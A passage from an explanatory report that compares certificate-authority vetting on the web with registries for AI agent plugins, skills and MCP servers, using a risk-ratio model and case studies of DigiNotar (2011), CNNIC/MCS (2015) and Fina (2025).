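# How institutional vetting of AI components can raise risk: lessons from web certificates

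## How one body's approval is relied on by many, and when it can raise risk

Institutional vetting means having one body examine a product so that many other people do not have to. Drug regulators do this, as do laboratories that test electrical appliances. Software's longest public experience of vetting comes from the web, where organisations called certificate authorities (CAs) have, since the mid-1990s, signed statements that bind a website to a cryptographic key. Browsers accept those statements on behalf of their users. AI companies now run similar arrangements. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running programs and calling outside services. Many of its abilities come from components written by strangers, and someone has to decide which of those components to allow.

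An approver is a body whose verdict others rely on, such as a certificate authority, a registry (a catalogue from which people or agents install things), a scanner vendor, a company's security team or a government reviewer. A relying party is a person, program or agent that acts on the verdict without having made it. A component is the thing the approver judges, such as a model, a software package, a plugin or a skill (a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a task).

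A competent approver keeps some bad components out, but its approval can also change how relying parties behave. They may do less checking of their own because someone else has approved the component, which this report calls complacency. More of them may install it, and they may give it more power than they would give an unvetted program. When the approver makes a mistake, the mistake affects all of them.

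### How a browser accepts a website

A browser relies on a root store, the list of certificate authorities (CAs) it accepts. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the terms for Chrome's list. A CA has to show why it deserves a place, and its value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it.

When someone opens a bank's site, the bank's server sends a certificate containing the site's domain name and public key. The signature on it usually belongs to a subordinate CA, which gets its power to issue certificates from another CA. The browser therefore checks the subordinate's own certificate for the signature of the CA above it, and continues upward until it reaches a root in the store or runs out of signatures. It also checks that the name matches the address, that the certificate is valid on today's date, and that the server holds the matching private key.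 If every check passes, the page loads without any decision by the visitor, who in most cases could not name the CA that the browser relied on.

In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser traces the design to the X.509 standard and Netscape's first deployment in 1995. Its designers assumed that CAs would not issue certificates fraudulently, that browsers would reject withdrawn ones, and that the list of roots would stay stable. They also let any CA on the list issue a valid certificate for any domain, so a bank that chose its CA carefully was still exposed to careless ones.

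Chrome trusts more organisations than its root store lists. An outside organisation can run a subordinate certificate authority (CA) whose signatures Chrome accepts, without appearing in the root store. Google calls this an externally operated CA and holds the root's owner responsible for it. Companies and users can also add trusted CAs. On Windows, according to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Chrome automatically picks up certificates from the machine's own stores.

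Certificates expire automatically. Revocation withdraws a single approval before it expires, but it depends on the browser receiving notice, and Zeltser notes that browsers checked on a best-effort basis and by default continued with the connection when the check failed. The CA/Browser Forum, the consortium of CAs and browser makers that writes the common rules, has gradually cut certificate lifetimes, which limits how long a bad certificate can do damage. Lifetimes fell from 60 months in 2012 to 200 days in 2026, and the current schedule cuts them to 100 days in 2027 and 47 in 2029. The most severe measure is distrust, which removes an approver from the root store so that its approvals stop counting. Google can do this gradually by honouring certificates the CA issued before a cut-off date until they expire and rejecting later ones.

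On the blog Unmitigated Risk, the security practitioner Ryan Hurst distinguishes the chain of signatures from the hierarchy of accountability behind it, and argues that nearly every interesting failure of the system occurs in the gap between them. A browser can check mathematically whether a CA signed something, but whether that CA deserved its place on the list of trusted CAs depends on audits, incident reports and the judgement of someone at a browser company.

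### How an agent comes to run a component

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows a similar path. Its plugins can contain skills, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and MCP servers (programs that offer agents tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol). According to Anthropic, Claude Code adds the company's official marketplace, or registry, the first time a user starts an interactive terminal session, much as a browser comes with a root store. The user picks a plugin, views a pane that can list what it will add, and chooses whether to install it for every project on the machine, for one project, or for everyone who works on a shared repository. Claude Code then fetches the plugin and any other plugins it declares as dependencies. By default, it automatically updates plugins from the official marketplace, but not those from community or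 third-party marketplaces.

Once a person has agreed to install a skill, the agent decides when to use it, perhaps weeks later. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent first loads only a short description of each skill, then reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and runs the bundled scripts if it needs them.

For MCP servers, the resemblance to certificates is even closer. The protocol's maintainers opened an official registry in September 2025 and presented it as a single upstream source that public marketplaces and private company catalogues could copy and build on (Model Context Protocol, 2025). An author publishing under a name such as com.example/server must prove control of example.com with either a DNS record or a file on its website. CAs confirm control of a domain in nearly the same way. For names that begin with io.github,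 the author logs in to the matching GitHub account, according to Model Context Protocol's publishing instructions.

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* has maintainers mark a removed server as deleted but keep its data available. Downstream catalogues can then choose whether to drop the server, roughly as browsers could choose whether to act on a certificate's revocation. The closest equivalent to distrusting a certificate authority is a user's removal of a whole marketplace from Claude Code, which is more abrupt than Chrome's phase-outs because it uninstalls every plugin that came from the marketplace. Model files take a similar route, from an uploader's account through a public catalogue to any program that fetches them by name.

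The parallel with web certificates ends once the component runs. A website with a valid certificate is still confined by the browser, but Red Hat (2026) warns that a plugin inherits all the user's permissions, and that its skill may invoke a command that calls a script that reaches an MCP server, although the user agreed to none of these individually. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that after one approval a skill can keep reading and writing files, downloading code and opening network connections with no further prompt. They add that what a skill can do depends a good deal on where it runs. The same skill file runs in a confined environment, or sandbox, on Anthropic's Claude API, but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, which has since gained optional isolation modes.

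### Four things an approval may assert

Approval of a component may cover its authorship (who published it), its integrity (whether the content is unaltered), its safety, or its fitness for a particular use. A component can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, a criminal can register a domain, obtain a valid certificate for it, and serve malware that reaches the victim unaltered.

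Certificates concern who is behind a site, even extended validation (EV) certificates, for which the CA investigates the legal entity. The CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2026) limit the certificate to the subject's identity, exclude its behaviour, and disclaim any assurance that the business is honest, complies with the law or is "safe" to deal with. Yet one page earlier, they list helping to establish a business's legitimacy and to address phishing among the certificate's secondary purposes. A shopper could easily but wrongly take legitimacy to include safety.

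Integrity checks usually rely on a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. For one package format, Model Context Protocol requires publishers to supply a hash. The registry does not validate it, but the user's client program compares it with the file before installing. A match shows only that the file is the one the publisher described, so a program that steals credentials would also pass if the publisher supplied its hash.

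Readers can easily misunderstand what the registry has verified about a remote server, which runs on someone else's machine. The name com.example/weather shows that the server's publisher controls example.com. But as Model Context Protocol points out, the registry does not check that the address the entry sends the agent to is on example.com. Someone who assumes from the verified name that the tool runs there may send it company data for that reason.

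The official registry's operators promise very little on safety. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* leaves security scanning to the package registries that host the code and to downstream marketplaces. The moderation policy warns users to assume minimal or no moderation, and the operators do not remove servers merely for having security vulnerabilities. The operators disclose these limits openly, but a component can still pass through several catalogues whose operators each assume another did the scanning. Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, and states that it does not security-audit any MCP server. For plugins, Anthropic's submission portal checks that the submitter's GitHub account has write access to the plugin's repository. This is again evidence of authorship, but a person who sees the entry in a directory under Anthropic's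 name may well assume that somebody also tested the code.

Fitness is the hardest of the four for a central body to judge. Liu and colleagues scanned tens of thousands of skills and found the highest rate of apparent vulnerabilities, 67.4%, among skills for security testing. They caution that the figure mixes real faults with what such tools legitimately do. A skill that searches for stored passwords may be right for a hired penetration tester but a hazard on an accountant's laptop, and the approver cannot see where it will be installed. Hurst makes the equivalent point about certificates: "Public trust gives you authenticated identity, not authorization." A certificate for payments.example.com establishes that whoever controls the domain is at the other end of the connection, but not whether that party is an approved supplier.

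### The case for central vetting

Most people cannot examine a component themselves, and many would not do it if they could. Liu and colleagues observe that users accept whole skills without reviewing what those skills can do, and grow tired of the permission prompts that appear later. An approver that catches any problems at all helps these users.

Economies of scale are just as important. In December 2025 the same researchers collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces and, after filtering, analysed 31,132 of them with a scanner that combined fixed rules with language-model classifiers. It found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% and high-severity patterns that suggest malice in 5.2%. The study counts careless code and excessive permissions as vulnerabilities, along with outright theft. Tested against skills that people had labelled by hand, the scanner found 82.5% of the vulnerable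 ones, and 86.7% of its alarms were correct. Labelling 500 skills by hand had taken two person-months, so the full set would take more than ten person-years. No individual user will do that much work, but a registry has to do it only once, or can hand most of it to a machine. A registry can also remove a malicious skill for everybody after a single report, whereas a user who discovers one alone protects only one machine.

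Recent history also offers some support for review. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugin store of 2023 and 2024 required every plugin to pass a review that was part automated and part human. Li and colleagues contrast it with the MCP ecosystem and the major community marketplaces for skills, which require no security review. They report that one malicious campaign against skill users accumulated more than 1.7 million installations during July 2026 before anyone disrupted it. The comparison favours review but does not isolate its effect, because ChatGPT plugins also ran on their providers' servers and could make only the calls that their manifests declared. They also had few users, so attackers had less to gain.

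Of the reasons to rely on a shared approver, expertise deserves the most suspicion, because an approver with far more resources than any of its users may still check the wrong things. CAs undergo regular audits, but Hurst notes that the auditors are usually accountants, not security specialists. They often sample a small number of transactions from evidence supplied by the company under audit, which also pays for the audit.

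### The risk ratio

These considerations pull in different directions, and a simple ratio helps to weigh them. Let b be the share of bad components among those on offer, m the chance that a bad one passes the user's own checks, and e the exposure, meaning the number of users multiplied by the authority that each one grants. Expected harm is then proportional to b × m × e. With 0 for the situation before approval and 1 for the situation after it, the change in risk is

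R = (b1/b0) × (m1/m0) × (e1/e0)

Approval lowers expected harm if R is below 1 and raises it if R is above 1.

Take an approver that does its job well and cuts the share of bad components from 1% to 0.1%. Users who once caught four bad components in five now catch only one in five, so m rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Exposure triples. R is then 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2, so a catalogue with a tenth of its former share of bad components produces 20% more expected harm. The numbers are illustrative, and small changes to them alter the verdict:

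| Case | b1/b0 | m1/m0 | e1/e0 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users relax, exposure triples | 0.1 | 4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Users check exactly as much as before (or never checked), exposure triples | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Users relax, exposure stays the same | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Users relax, exposure triples, approver removes 82.5% of bad components | 0.175 | 4 | 3 | 2.1 |

The last row uses the detection rate that Liu and colleagues measured and assumes that bad components are rare. A scanner with that detection rate lowers risk only if m and e together grow by less than a factor of about 5.7.

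Users who never checked anything already had an m of 1, which cannot rise, so they keep nearly all the benefit of a cleaner catalogue. The loss falls on people who used to check carefully. If m ends at 0.8 and the other figures stay as in the first row, approval does net harm only where users previously let through fewer than 24% of bad components. Many populations let through more than that, and central vetting lowers their risk even under these pessimistic assumptions.

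R measures total harm, which is not always what a user cares about. If exposure tripled because three times as many people installed the component, each person's risk fell to 0.4 of its earlier level, and the additional harm came with many more people having something useful. Some of the new users may have switched from a worse catalogue, in which case their exposure is not new. If exposure tripled instead because each user granted the component three times the authority, each user's risk rose by 20%. R also leaves out benefits, which Google's test for a root weighs against risk.

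In practice, the three terms probably do not vary independently, though multiplying them can suggest that they do. The bad components that get past a competent approver are likely to be the better disguised ones, so m can rise even among users who check as carefully as before.

### Two shapes of concentration

R is an average, so it doesn't show how much harm varies from year to year. Suppose 1,000 users each face a 1% annual chance of harm from a bad component. If they choose and check components independently, about ten are harmed in a typical year, and a year with more than 25 victims would be extremely rare. If all 1,000 instead rely on one approver that has a 1% annual chance of failing in a way that harms every one of them, the expected number of victims is still ten a year, but they are all harmed at once, in one year out of 100 on average. This is a common-mode failure, in which one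 fault makes many systems fail together because they share a part or a judgement.

When 1,000 users rely on one approver, a single failure can harm all of them at once, leaving them to compete for the same few incident responders. If only ten were harmed, they could get help from the other 990. Attackers who would ignore a single user also have good reason to spend a year attacking the approver. The risk is harder to judge from past failures too, because an approver with a 1% annual failure rate has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, so its record would probably look the same as that of an approver ten times safer.

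Adding approvers spreads the risk only if a relying party needs more than one of them to agree. On the web, one has generally been enough. If each of n approvers independently has a chance p of failing in a given year, and any failure lets a bad approval through, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With an illustrative p of 0.5%, that is about 53% a year for 150 approvers and about 5% for ten. Real approvers share software, auditors and bad habits, so their failures tend to cluster. Clustering makes failures occur in fewer years, but makes those years worse.

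A website's owner can reduce n for its own domain. Zeltser explains that, under Certification Authority Authorization, the owner publishes a DNS record naming the CAs allowed to issue certificates for the domain, and that since 2017 every CA has had to check such records before issuing. Because the CA does this check itself, the record is a weak defence against a CA that skips the check or that an intruder controls. Browser makers control the root stores, and Google has started to trim its own. From September 2027, Chrome's root store will generally hold no more than two root certificates per CA owner. That leaves thieves fewer root keys to steal, but doesn't change the number of organisations that can make a mistake.

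## DigiNotar, 2011: one breached approver could vouch for any website

DigiNotar was a small Dutch company that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. By 2011 it ran dozens of certificate authorities on eight servers. It sold certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures, and for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's own certificate system. Browsers around the world trusted its root certificate. That summer an intruder used DigiNotar's servers to make false certificates for Google and many other sites, and someone then used one of them to intercept Google traffic in Iran. The fullest account comes from Fox-IT, a security firm that DigiNotar hired on 30 August and that later worked for the Dutch Interior Ministry.

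### From a web server to the signing keys

*Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the break-in to 17 June 2011. The intruder entered through two public web servers running an outdated version of the website software DotNetNuke, which had known security holes. A configuration file on one of the servers contained a password for a database server in the office network, and the firewall allowed the connection. The CA servers were in a separate network segment with no direct access from the internet, but by 1 July the intruder had reached them by tunnelling remote-desktop sessions through machines they already controlled.

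The first attempts to get the servers to sign certificates date from 2 July, but no server issued one for *.google.com, which covers Google's subdomains, until 10 July. By midnight that day there were 283 false certificates, and another 124 followed on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July. The 531 known false certificates used 53 names, including Facebook, Skype, the CIA and the anonymity network Tor, and Fox-IT could not rule out others.

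DigiNotar had an automated test that compared issued certificates with its office records, but the test was not working until 19 July. Once it ran again, staff found that the two did not match, revoked the false certificates they could identify, and called in an outside security firm. They revoked more on 21 and 27 July. On 28 July they learned that someone at an Iranian address had checked the status of a false certificate. At the end of the month the company believed it had contained the intrusion, and it still had not told the public, the browser makers or the government. According to *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the Dutch government's audit service, DigiNotar's contract required it to report serious incidents to Logius, the agency that ran PKIoverheid.

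The clean-up missed one Google certificate, and mass use of it began on 4 August. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning on a Google support forum. Germany's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, Govcert, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August. DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening, while the interception was still spreading to new addresses. By then its status server had answered "good" to 654,313 queries about the certificate, from 298,140 IP addresses. About 95% of the queries came from Iran, and most of the others that Fox-IT sampled came from proxies and similar relays. The number of people affected is less certain, because several users can share an address, one user can have several, and old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 never sent these queries.

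### Why Gmail users in Iran depended on a Dutch company

Fox-IT thinks the attacker most likely planted forged entries in the DNS servers that translate site names into addresses, so that a request for Gmail went to the attacker's machine. Normally the attack would then have failed, because the machine would have had no certificate for Google from a CA in the browser's root store. But DigiNotar was in the root store, so the false certificate it had signed passed all the browser's usual checks.

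Because any listed CA could vouch for any domain, an Iranian who had never heard of DigiNotar depended on its security as much as a Dutch notary did. In the risk ratio above, exposure grew with the number of people whose browsers accepted DigiNotar's certificates, however few customers the company had. In *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom counted hundreds of certificate companies worldwide and asked whether the whole system was safe.

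The attacker could intercept passwords and login cookies as well as messages in transit. A stolen password or cookie would let the attacker open the whole mailbox, read documents stored with Google, and use password-reset emails to take over accounts elsewhere.

Chrome had an additional check for Google's own sites, called certificate pinning. Google had built into the browser a list of the keys it expected in those sites' certificate chains. Chrome rejected any chain that contained none of these keys, even if it passed all the normal tests. DigiNotar's keys were not on the list, so Chrome blocked the page and displayed the warning that the Iranian user posted.

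Google could do this check because it made both the browser and the websites, and knew which CAs it used. The check did not protect people who opened Gmail in a browser without the same list, and a list for Google's sites could not detect a false certificate for Yahoo. Even with Chrome's warnings, the mass interception lasted more than three weeks before the forum post. Still, a narrow check that did not rely on DigiNotar's standing as a CA caught what DigiNotar's staff had missed. Other site owners later got some of the same protection from limits on issuance and from Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs.

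### What the audits had covered

DigiNotar had passed the audits that its role required. Dirkx describes a full audit every three years against the Dutch TTP.NL scheme and the norms of the European standards body ETSI, with partial audits in the years between. An accredited private auditor carried them out. The latest audit report on DigiNotar dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in. The Interior Ministry's policy directorate regarded the company as a trusted party that an outside auditor had examined and approved.

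Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”*, Fox-IT's interim report, lists what the investigators found in September:

- All the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password opened every one of them.
- The password was weak enough to guess by brute force.
- The public web servers ran outdated, unpatched software.
- The servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection, and the most critical ones contained malicious software that such protection can normally detect.
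- DigiNotar had no secure central logging.

DigiNotar's physical security was excellent. Staff had to pass a set of interlocking doors, a hand scanner and a PIN pad to reach the main servers. The procedure for approving a certificate required two people. The network's division into zones followed best practice on paper, but the firewall had 156 rules, with several exceptions for traffic between zones, and administrators could reach every system by remote desktop. An auditor who inspected only the building, the procedures and the network diagram would have had good reason to be impressed.

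Some of the faults may have appeared after March, since software can go out of date in three months. The shared domain and the missing log server look more like long-standing design decisions, and an audit of the technical set-up should have found them. Dirkx explains how an audit could miss them. Some audits looked mainly at management controls while others also examined the technical implementation, but the government's supervisors gave this difference little weight. The audits were always announced in advance and usually ended in approval. If, for example, 95% of well-run CAs and 80% of badly run ones pass, a pass raises the odds that a CA is well run by a factor of only about 1.2.

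The supervisors had added very little checking of their own. OPTA, the telecoms regulator responsible for electronic signatures, normally asked for the audit report around August and had not yet requested the March report. The policy directorate assumed that DigiNotar kept its systems separate, and it trusted the auditor. Dirkx suggests that this trust may partly explain why the government had no risk analysis covering the organisations it depended on and no overview of the certificates in use. This is complacency as defined above, in a government department rather than a hurried consumer, but one review written after the event cannot establish that the trust caused the neglect.

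Audits like these can provide evidence that a company has procedures and follows them while an auditor is present. They are a poor basis for deciding how much damage a breach of the company should be able to cause.

### Why revoking certificates one by one could not work

A CA needs a certificate's serial number to revoke it. DigiNotar's logs recorded the name on each certificate but not its serial number, and the intruder had deleted or altered database records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recovered 332 of the 531 false certificates from the databases, and the forum post supplied one more. Only log entries remained for the other 198. Staff could revoke the Google certificate only by creating a second certificate with the same serial number and revoking that one.

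The status server made matters worse because, under the standard then in force, it normally returned "good" when a browser checked a serial number missing from its records. On 1 September, DigiNotar followed Fox-IT's advice and had the server return "revoked" for such numbers instead. The change did not protect browsers that skipped the check. Fox-IT also believed that the CA software might be able to produce a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, differing only in its key. The server would have returned "good" for both, since a status query contains only the serial number.

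No one could show that particular CAs had escaped compromise, either. The intruder controlled the servers that held the logs, so a clean log proved nothing. The signing keys were in a separate hardware device that worked only after an employee had inserted a smartcard, so a paper record of when each card was in use could have cleared some of the CAs. DigiNotar could say only that one card, for a CA that served payment terminals, had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. Several other CAs automatically signed new lists of revoked certificates, so their keys were active and within the intruder's reach.

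Fox-IT concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected CAs, including those dated before the break-in. Industry standards required DigiNotar to revoke all of them and software makers to remove the CAs from their trust lists. The Dutch government stopped trusting DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that still trusted it did the same. On 20 September a court declared the company bankrupt. Later distrust decisions involved more bargaining over dates, but because DigiNotar's records were missing, nobody could identify a smaller group of certificates to distrust.

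### A government that could not switch at once

The Dutch state supervised DigiNotar and was also one of the largest parties relying on its certificates. PKIoverheid certificates secured services including citizens' logins, vehicle registration and the property register. In a debate in the lower house of parliament, one member pointed out that people were required to use some of the affected sites, such as the tax authority's.

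The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie) recounts the crisis day by day in its review, *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*. On 30 August DigiNotar told Govcert that the intruder had compromised only its own-brand certificates, and that week the government reassured its users. On the afternoon of 2 September, Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out false PKIoverheid certificates, which are issued under the Dutch state's root. That night the cabinet agreed with DigiNotar's American owner to take over the company's operations, partly to stop browser makers from rejecting every certificate under that root, including those issued by other companies.

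Immediate distrust would also have caused damage. Microsoft planned to block DigiNotar's certificates in a Windows update on 6 September, which threatened to cut connections between the computers of government bodies, courts and businesses. Officials saw that they would lose credibility if they called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, but that calling the certificates unsafe might itself cause the disruption. They persuaded Microsoft to make the update optional in the Netherlands for a week. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case*, a legal commentary, notes that this delay meant possibly compromised transactions between citizens and government could continue.

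The delay was useful because nobody had a list of which public bodies used which certificates, or for what, and officials had to compile one during the crisis. They formed seven teams of specialists to help municipalities, while lawyers still had about 13,000 certificates to replace. On 14 September the regulator, OPTA, withdrew DigiNotar's registration for electronic signatures, although the Interior Ministry wanted a gradual migration. Affected organisations, including other public bodies, took OPTA to court. Even in November, when nearly all of DigiNotar's certificates had been revoked, the tax administration kept using a set of its own and accepted the remaining risk.

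Dirkx judged that services were not seriously disrupted in the end, and Fox-IT never proved that the intruder had made a false government certificate. The harm in the Netherlands was therefore mostly the expense and confusion of replacing certificates that might have been sound.

### Weak security, unlimited scope and silence

The interception in Iran needed all three failings, so dividing the blame among them by percentage makes little sense. But we can compare how much difference removing each one would have made.

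Better security at DigiNotar would have stopped this break-in, but probably not attacks on other certificate authorities. The intruder left a script containing a phrase that investigators had also found after a March 2011 break-in at Comodo, another certificate authority. That break-in had also produced false certificates. If DigiNotar had kept the attacker out, the attacker could have tried any other authority that browsers accepted.

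Limiting which domains each CA could vouch for would have worked whichever CA the attacker breached, as long as that CA had no authority over Google's names. None of the internet domains on Fox-IT's list of false certificates ends in .nl, so a rule confining DigiNotar to Dutch domains would have made all the listed certificates useless. The list overstates the case somewhat, because Fox-IT recognised false certificates by their conspicuous names and could have missed one for an ordinary Dutch site. DigiNotar also had legitimate business outside .nl, which would have complicated the rule. Neither point matters much for Gmail users in Iran.

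DigiNotar's silence added greatly to the harm. The company discovered the false certificates 16 days before the mass interception began, but the news did not break until late August. Most browser makers then stopped trusting its certificates within about a week. The same speed in July would have protected users who kept their browsers up to date. However, browser makers might have moved more slowly on a report of a contained intrusion than on evidence of a live attack. If they had blocked only the serial numbers that DigiNotar knew about, the Google certificate used in the interception would have remained valid.

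DigiNotar could also have found that certificate in August, when its status server was receiving an average of about 25,000 queries a day, mostly from Iran, about a serial number missing from its records. Fox-IT's reconstruction dates the company's discovery of the problem to 19 July. *Dutch government websites safety not guaranteed* (2011), a news item, relays a Radio Netherlands report that the company had known since 19 June. That would make its silence much worse, but the matching day suggests that someone got the month wrong.

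In the Netherlands, a limit on scope would have changed little, because issuing certificates for Dutch public bodies was DigiNotar's proper job. Prompt disclosure would have given the government about six weeks to find and replace its certificates before the crisis of 2 September. Separate, trustworthy logs might have made it unnecessary to replace many of them.

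## Delegated approvers: MCS Holdings in 2015 and Fina in 2025

Browser makers had admitted DigiNotar to their root stores themselves, but none had ever examined MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company that in March 2015 held the same power to vouch for any website. A Chinese certificate authority (CA) had given it that power for a test. Ten years later, again without a break-in, a small Croatian CA, Fina, signed certificates for an internet address that belonged to the American company Cloudflare. Windows software would have accepted the certificates because Microsoft's root store listed Fina, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari would have refused them.

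### How a subordinate CA inherits its parent's power

Every certificate has a field that states whether its holder may sign other certificates. A bank's website certificate doesn't allow this, so browsers reject any certificate the bank signs with that key. A CA creates a subordinate by signing a certificate that does allow it. Browsers then accept the subordinate's signature wherever they would accept the CA's, for any domain. Unless the CA also limits the length of the chain, the subordinate can create further subordinates.

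A parent can restrict a subordinate in the certificate or in a contract. Browsers enforce only the restrictions in the certificate, because they have no access to the contract. Engineers call a subordinate certificate "unconstrained" if it has no technical limits.

A CA can hand over this power by accident. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* describes how TURKTRUST, a Turkish CA, applied a policy from its test system to its production system in 2011. As a result, two customers who should have received ordinary website certificates got unconstrained subordinate certificates. Sixteen months later, one of these was used to issue a false certificate for google.com, after the organisation that held it had loaded it into a device for intercepting traffic. Nobody established whether the organisation knew what the certificate could do.

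In 2013, the French government's CA, ANSSI, lost control of its power to issue certificates. One of its subordinate CAs, which Microsoft's *Improperly Issued Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* (2013) identifies as the Treasury directorate, wanted to block websites it considered unsafe. Against ANSSI's policy, it created another subordinate CA and loaded that CA's certificate into its firewall. ANSSI revoked the certificate when it found out.

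### CNNIC's test certificate for MCS Holdings

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) is a non-profit organisation under the Cyberspace Administration of China. In 2015 all the major root stores included it. MCS wanted to run a subordinate CA in the long term, and CNNIC gave it a certificate to practise with. The certificate was labelled as a test and valid for 23 days, but unconstrained. MCS promised in its contract to issue certificates only for domains it owned or controlled.

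Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015) explains that under Mozilla's rules, a parent CA had to either limit a subordinate technically or disclose it publicly and have it audited. CNNIC did neither. MCS had no written practices for running a CA, and nobody had assessed the conditions in which it would keep the key. CNNIC's published practice statement did not provide for outside subordinates. CNNIC replied that the contract was enough for a test certificate.

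MCS told Mozilla that CNNIC had given it no instructions on storing the key, so it used what it thought was its most secure system, a firewall that could also intercept encrypted traffic. When someone behind such a firewall opens a website, the firewall responds in the site's place with a certificate it generates itself at that moment. It then opens its own connection to the real site and reads the traffic as it passes it along.

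Some companies openly intercept their employees' traffic to inspect it. They usually sign the substitute certificates with a CA certificate they generated themselves, according to CIO's *Egyptian company says rogue Google SSL certificates were a mistake*. Browsers reject these certificates unless the company has set up the computer to accept them, so it can intercept traffic only from machines it manages. MCS's firewall signed with a key that browsers everywhere already accepted, so it could also have intercepted traffic from a visitor's laptop.

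In a message to Mozilla's public mailing list, An Yin (2015) of CNNIC passed on MCS's account of the following days. The test began on a Thursday. Over the Egyptian weekend, Friday and Saturday, an engineer browsed the web in Chrome on a computer in the test laboratory. The firewall, with its interception policy switched on, generated certificates for every site the engineer visited, including Google's. Chrome checked the Google certificates against its built-in list of Google's keys, the same check that had exposed the DigiNotar attack, and Google learned of the problem on Friday 20 March.

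The discovery depended on the engineer's choice of browser and websites. In *Maintaining digital certificate security*, Google's account of the incident, Langley (2015) thought the firewall had probably also made certificates for other sites. Most of those sites had no such list to protect them. If the engineer had visited only unprotected sites, the subordinate certificate would probably have expired on 3 April without any browser maker hearing of it.

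An audit would probably not have found it either. The rules required CAs to review a sample of at least 3% of their certificates each quarter, and a random sample of 3% misses any given certificate 97% of the time. Mozilla added that even an auditor who came across it might not have reported it, because it had already expired.

The false certificates did almost no harm. Neither Google nor CNNIC believed they had left MCS's test network. Mozilla still called CNNIC's conduct "egregious", mainly because CNNIC had broken its own practice statement by giving an unconstrained certificate to a company it had not vetted.

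Google, Mozilla and Microsoft blocked the MCS certificate within days, but they disagreed about CNNIC. An Yin asked Mozilla to keep CNNIC's root because the false certificates were unintentional. Google removed CNNIC from its products but, for a limited time, still accepted existing certificates on a published list. Mozilla's *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* (2015) announced that Firefox would reject any CNNIC certificate dated 1 April 2015 or later. CNNIC set those dates itself and could have backdated new certificates, so Mozilla also asked for a full list of existing ones.

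Microsoft removed only the MCS certificate, according to its *Improperly Issued Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* (2015). In April, Threatpost's *Apple Leaves CNNIC Root in iOS, OSX Certificate Trust Lists* reported that a major security update had left CNNIC's root in place on iPhones and Macs. The campaign group GreatFire.org, in *Apple blocked CNNIC CA months after MITM attacks*, found that Apple had quietly published a list for partial trust in June. In the meantime, whether people still relied on CNNIC depended on their browser and device, and few users would have known they had a choice.

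### Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public DNS server, or resolver, at the IP address 1.1.1.1. A device that encrypts its look-ups has to reach the resolver before it can look up any name, so it connects by IP address, and the resolver's certificate has to contain that address. An attacker who held another certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could divert a device's traffic might read its look-ups and send it to the wrong addresses, if the device trusted the CA that issued the certificate.

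Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). In *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Fina's representative, Perincic, reports a thirteenth, for Oracle's address 2.2.2.2, and explains that staff made the certificates to test Fina's live system and entered the addresses by mistake. Fina's practice statement had allowed such test certificates since 2019, and its internal reviews had sampled only certificates that customers had requested. Fina also issued certificates without linting, an automated check for technical errors, because it had trouble setting up the software.

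Staff at both CNNIC and Fina seem to have treated a certificate as harmless because it was for a test. But browsers and operating systems handle a test certificate signed with a live key like any other certificate.

On the day the news broke, Ryan Hurst argued on Unmitigated Risk that after enough audits, at least one of the faulty certificates should have turned up in a sample. But if auditors had drawn 3% of all certificates at random, test certificates included, the chance of catching at least one of the thirteen would have been 1 − 0.97^13, or only about a third.

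Fina had opportunities to notice the problem itself. It revoked five of the twelve 1.1.1.1 certificates within about half an hour of issue, but the other seven stayed unrevoked for nine to 102 days. On the morning of 6 November 2024, it revoked three of them within five minutes. Someone at Fina was evidently tidying up, yet Fina issued six more after that date and says it identified the problem only in September 2025.

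Only some Windows users were at risk. Microsoft's root store included Fina by default, but those of Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not. Hurst points out that browsers usually connect to Cloudflare's resolver by name, and a certificate for the IP address would be useless against those connections. Software was at risk if it connected by IP address and used Microsoft's list, but an attacker would still have needed the private key and a way to intercept the traffic. Cloudflare found no sign of such an attack. Fina says that the keys never left its control and that it destroyed them, but Cloudflare cannot verify this.

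### Certificate Transparency, and who reads the logs

The certificates came to light because Fina had entered them in public logs. These logs belong to Certificate Transparency, a system that Google proposed after the DigiNotar attack so that a CA could no longer issue certificates unseen. It works as follows:

1. The CA sends a near-final version of the certificate to several logs, which independent organisations run.
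2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to its public record within a fixed time.
3. The CA normally puts the timestamps into the finished certificate.
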